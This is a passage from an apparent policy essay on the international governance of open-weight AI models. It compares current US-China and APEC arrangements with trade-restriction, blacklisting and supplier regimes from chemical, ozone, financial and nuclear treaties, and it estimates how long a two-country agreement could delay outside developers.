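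APEC's leaders, also meeting in Shenzhen, adopted the Shenzhen Outlook, which keeps the forum voluntary and non-binding, according to City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026). China had hoped for something on AI regulation, but the leaders only praised APEC's efforts to advance the discussion, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026). They did say members should respond to the malicious use of AI. Taiwan's delegation said members argued over wording shortly before adopting the text, including whether to write "AI" or "SI", according to 聯合新聞網's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026).

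| Arrangement | Does it bind anyone? | Does it mention release? | Does it mention non-state misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Its members, but only to the organisation's rules | Not in its published aims | Not in its published aims |
| APEC ministers' statement, July | No | Encourages open-source models with "strong security assurance" | Mentions deliberate misuse, but not by whom |
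| US-China dialogue | Politically, not legally | Bessent expects talks on testing before release | Not in the announcements, but officials had discussed it |
| US-China incident channel | Politically, not legally | No | Could cover it, but the triggers are undefined |
| Trump and Xi's "joint guardrails" | No published text | No details | No details |
| APEC leaders' Shenzhen Outlook | No | Not in the reported text | Mentions malicious use, but not by whom |

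None of these arrangements would require any state to stop a release. China's draft export controls would do more than all of them if Beijing adopted them and refused licences.

### Refusing to trade with outsiders

Several older agreements made it costly to stay outside. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans trade with non-members in Schedule 1 chemicals and, since April 2000, in Schedule 2 chemicals. The British factory that makes thiodiglycol, for example, can't sell it to a company in Egypt, which has never joined. When the United States debated ratification in 1997, the American chemical industry's trade association warned that staying out could put $600 million a year in exports at risk.

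Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. At least the first three have evidently put military considerations ahead of trade in chemicals. A state that joins under pressure may still not comply. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and the OPCW later found that its air force had used sarin again in 2017.

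The Montreal Protocol combined trade limits with payments. Its members stopped importing the controlled gases from non-members in 1990. They later banned exports of the gases to non-members and imports from them of products containing the gases, such as refrigerators. Poorer countries got more time to comply, and a fund set up in 1991 helped pay for new equipment. By 2009 every UN member had joined. Even so, scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted.

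An AI agreement could withhold advanced chips from non-members, as the CWC withholds chemicals. It could also copy the Montreal Protocol's rule on refrigerators by closing members' markets to services built on untested models. Both measures would hurt a country that wanted a large AI industry. But the ozone treaty's holdouts were vulnerable to isolation because members could withhold the product itself, whereas a country outside an AI agreement could still download every published model. Trade restrictions would therefore limit its ability to train new models, but not its use of published ones.

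### Lists, suppliers and searches

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts pressure on countries that have signed no agreement. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its experts assess a country's laws and how well they work, and it publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses and a "black list" of the worst. FATF has no power to punish anyone. Most of the pressure comes from banks, which check payments to and from listed countries more closely or avoid the business. A 2021 working paper from the International Monetary Fund found that capital flowing into a country fell by an average of 7.6% of its GDP after it was grey-listed.

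Pakistan spent more than four years on the grey list before it had reformed enough to be removed in 2022. The threat of listing has less effect on a country that already has little access to international finance, such as North Korea, which has been on the black list for years. Countries have also improved their laws more than their results. In 2022 FATF found that 76% of countries had adequate laws and other formal measures, but many put them into practice poorly.

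Cloud companies could take the role of the banks. If an AI task force listed a state for failing to supervise its developers, cloud companies elsewhere could run more checks on customers there or refuse to rent them large numbers of chips. The state would then lose easy access to foreign computing power, which would matter less if it had its own data centres.

The 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on what not to sell and to whom. The group began with seven countries, which started meeting after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its guidelines aren't legally binding, and members have made exceptions for political reasons. In 2008 they exempted India, which has never joined the NPT, largely because the United States wanted to sell it civilian nuclear technology. The Khan network also showed that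 a buyer could get parts made in countries outside the group.

Suppliers of chip-making equipment would be easier to organise because there are few of them. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States could withhold the machines, spare parts and engineers that a holdout would need to make advanced chips. South Korea could withhold memory. China is the one country that might be able to replace all of these, so withholding them would work best if China were a member of the agreement.

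Goods can still be smuggled, so in 2003 the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which more than 100 governments have promised to help stop shipments connected with weapons of mass destruction. It gives them no new legal right to board ships, and China has never joined. American officials credited it with the seizure of Khan's centrifuge parts on their way to Libya, but others involved said that operation had begun separately. For AI, the equivalent would be intercepting chips. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of smuggled Nvidia chips. Inspecting shipments would not stop model weights from being sent abroad over the internet.

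### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) combines several of these methods in its proposal for an International AI Organization, which would certify states rather than companies. Inspectors would check whether each country's regulator applied agreed minimum standards. Members could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. A country might have to adopt both bans to be certified, so each new member would add to the pressure on non-members.

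The proposal borrows from civil aviation, where a UN agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines and other governments can refuse to let badly supervised airlines land. Like national implementation, it suits AI because inspectors would deal with a few hundred officials instead of millions of users. A country with no AI companies could also qualify, which would discourage it from becoming a refuge later.

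The import ban would be the hardest part to enforce. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for a banned gas, but can't tell from a shirt whether its maker used an uncertified model to plan deliveries. The ban might work for software and online services, where a buyer can ask which model the seller uses. It would put little pressure on a state that mainly exports oil. The most useful things for members to withhold are again chips, along with the right to sell AI services to members.

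Certification would also do little about a ten-person group. A well-run country could pass inspection and still miss the group, because inspectors would judge the regulator's work, not whether every citizen obeyed.

### Whether Washington and Beijing would be enough

Some supporters of a treaty think an agreement between the United States and China would be enough. Those two countries have most of the leading developers and the largest cloud companies. Almost any other country that wanted to build a frontier model would need chips designed in one of them. Nearly every government also depends on one or the other for trade or defence, so joint pressure would be very hard to resist.

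The history of nuclear weapons gives this view some support. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the NPT together and pressed their allies to join. In the 1970s the United States made South Korea and Taiwan abandon secret weapons programmes. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, and today nine have them.

Having only nine nuclear-armed countries is a good result because each controls its own bombs, but nine would be too many if each could publish a dangerous open-weight model. Opponents of the view that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough therefore argue that it would only delay the next developer. For models at the current level, the delay might be very short, because Mistral could keep publishing from France if both countries stopped releases tomorrow.

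For a future model the delay could be longer. Suppose the first dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods, and the best developer outside the two countries can manage 10²⁵, which would keep 10,000 H100s busy for about a month. That developer has to wait until training is 100 times as efficient. At the 20-fold yearly gain that Scher expected, this would take

ln(100) ÷ ln(20) ≈ 1.5 years

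His 80% range, a gain of 2 to 200 times a year, gives a delay of about ten months to more than six and a half years. The true delay would probably be longer than his central figure. His rate includes what developers learn from stronger models, but if the two leaders had stopped, there would be no stronger model to learn from. If they adopted the MIRI draft's restrictions, much of the world's AI research would also have stopped. With only a threefold gain each year, the developer would need 4.2 years.

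Supporters of the two-country view can reply that a delay of this length is valuable, and that the United States and China would use it to bring in other states. The MIRI draft takes that approach. As a last resort, it would also allow members to sabotage or attack a project elsewhere that was close to creating superintelligence. That threat might deter a small state, but it would be far less credible against France, which has nuclear weapons and belongs to NATO.

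The length of the delay depends heavily on how many chips the developer outside the agreement can buy. If it could buy ten times as many, the delay at Scher's expected rate would fall from eighteen months to about nine. The United States and China could not prevent such purchases by themselves, so even an agreement meant for those two countries would need the cooperation of at least Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea.
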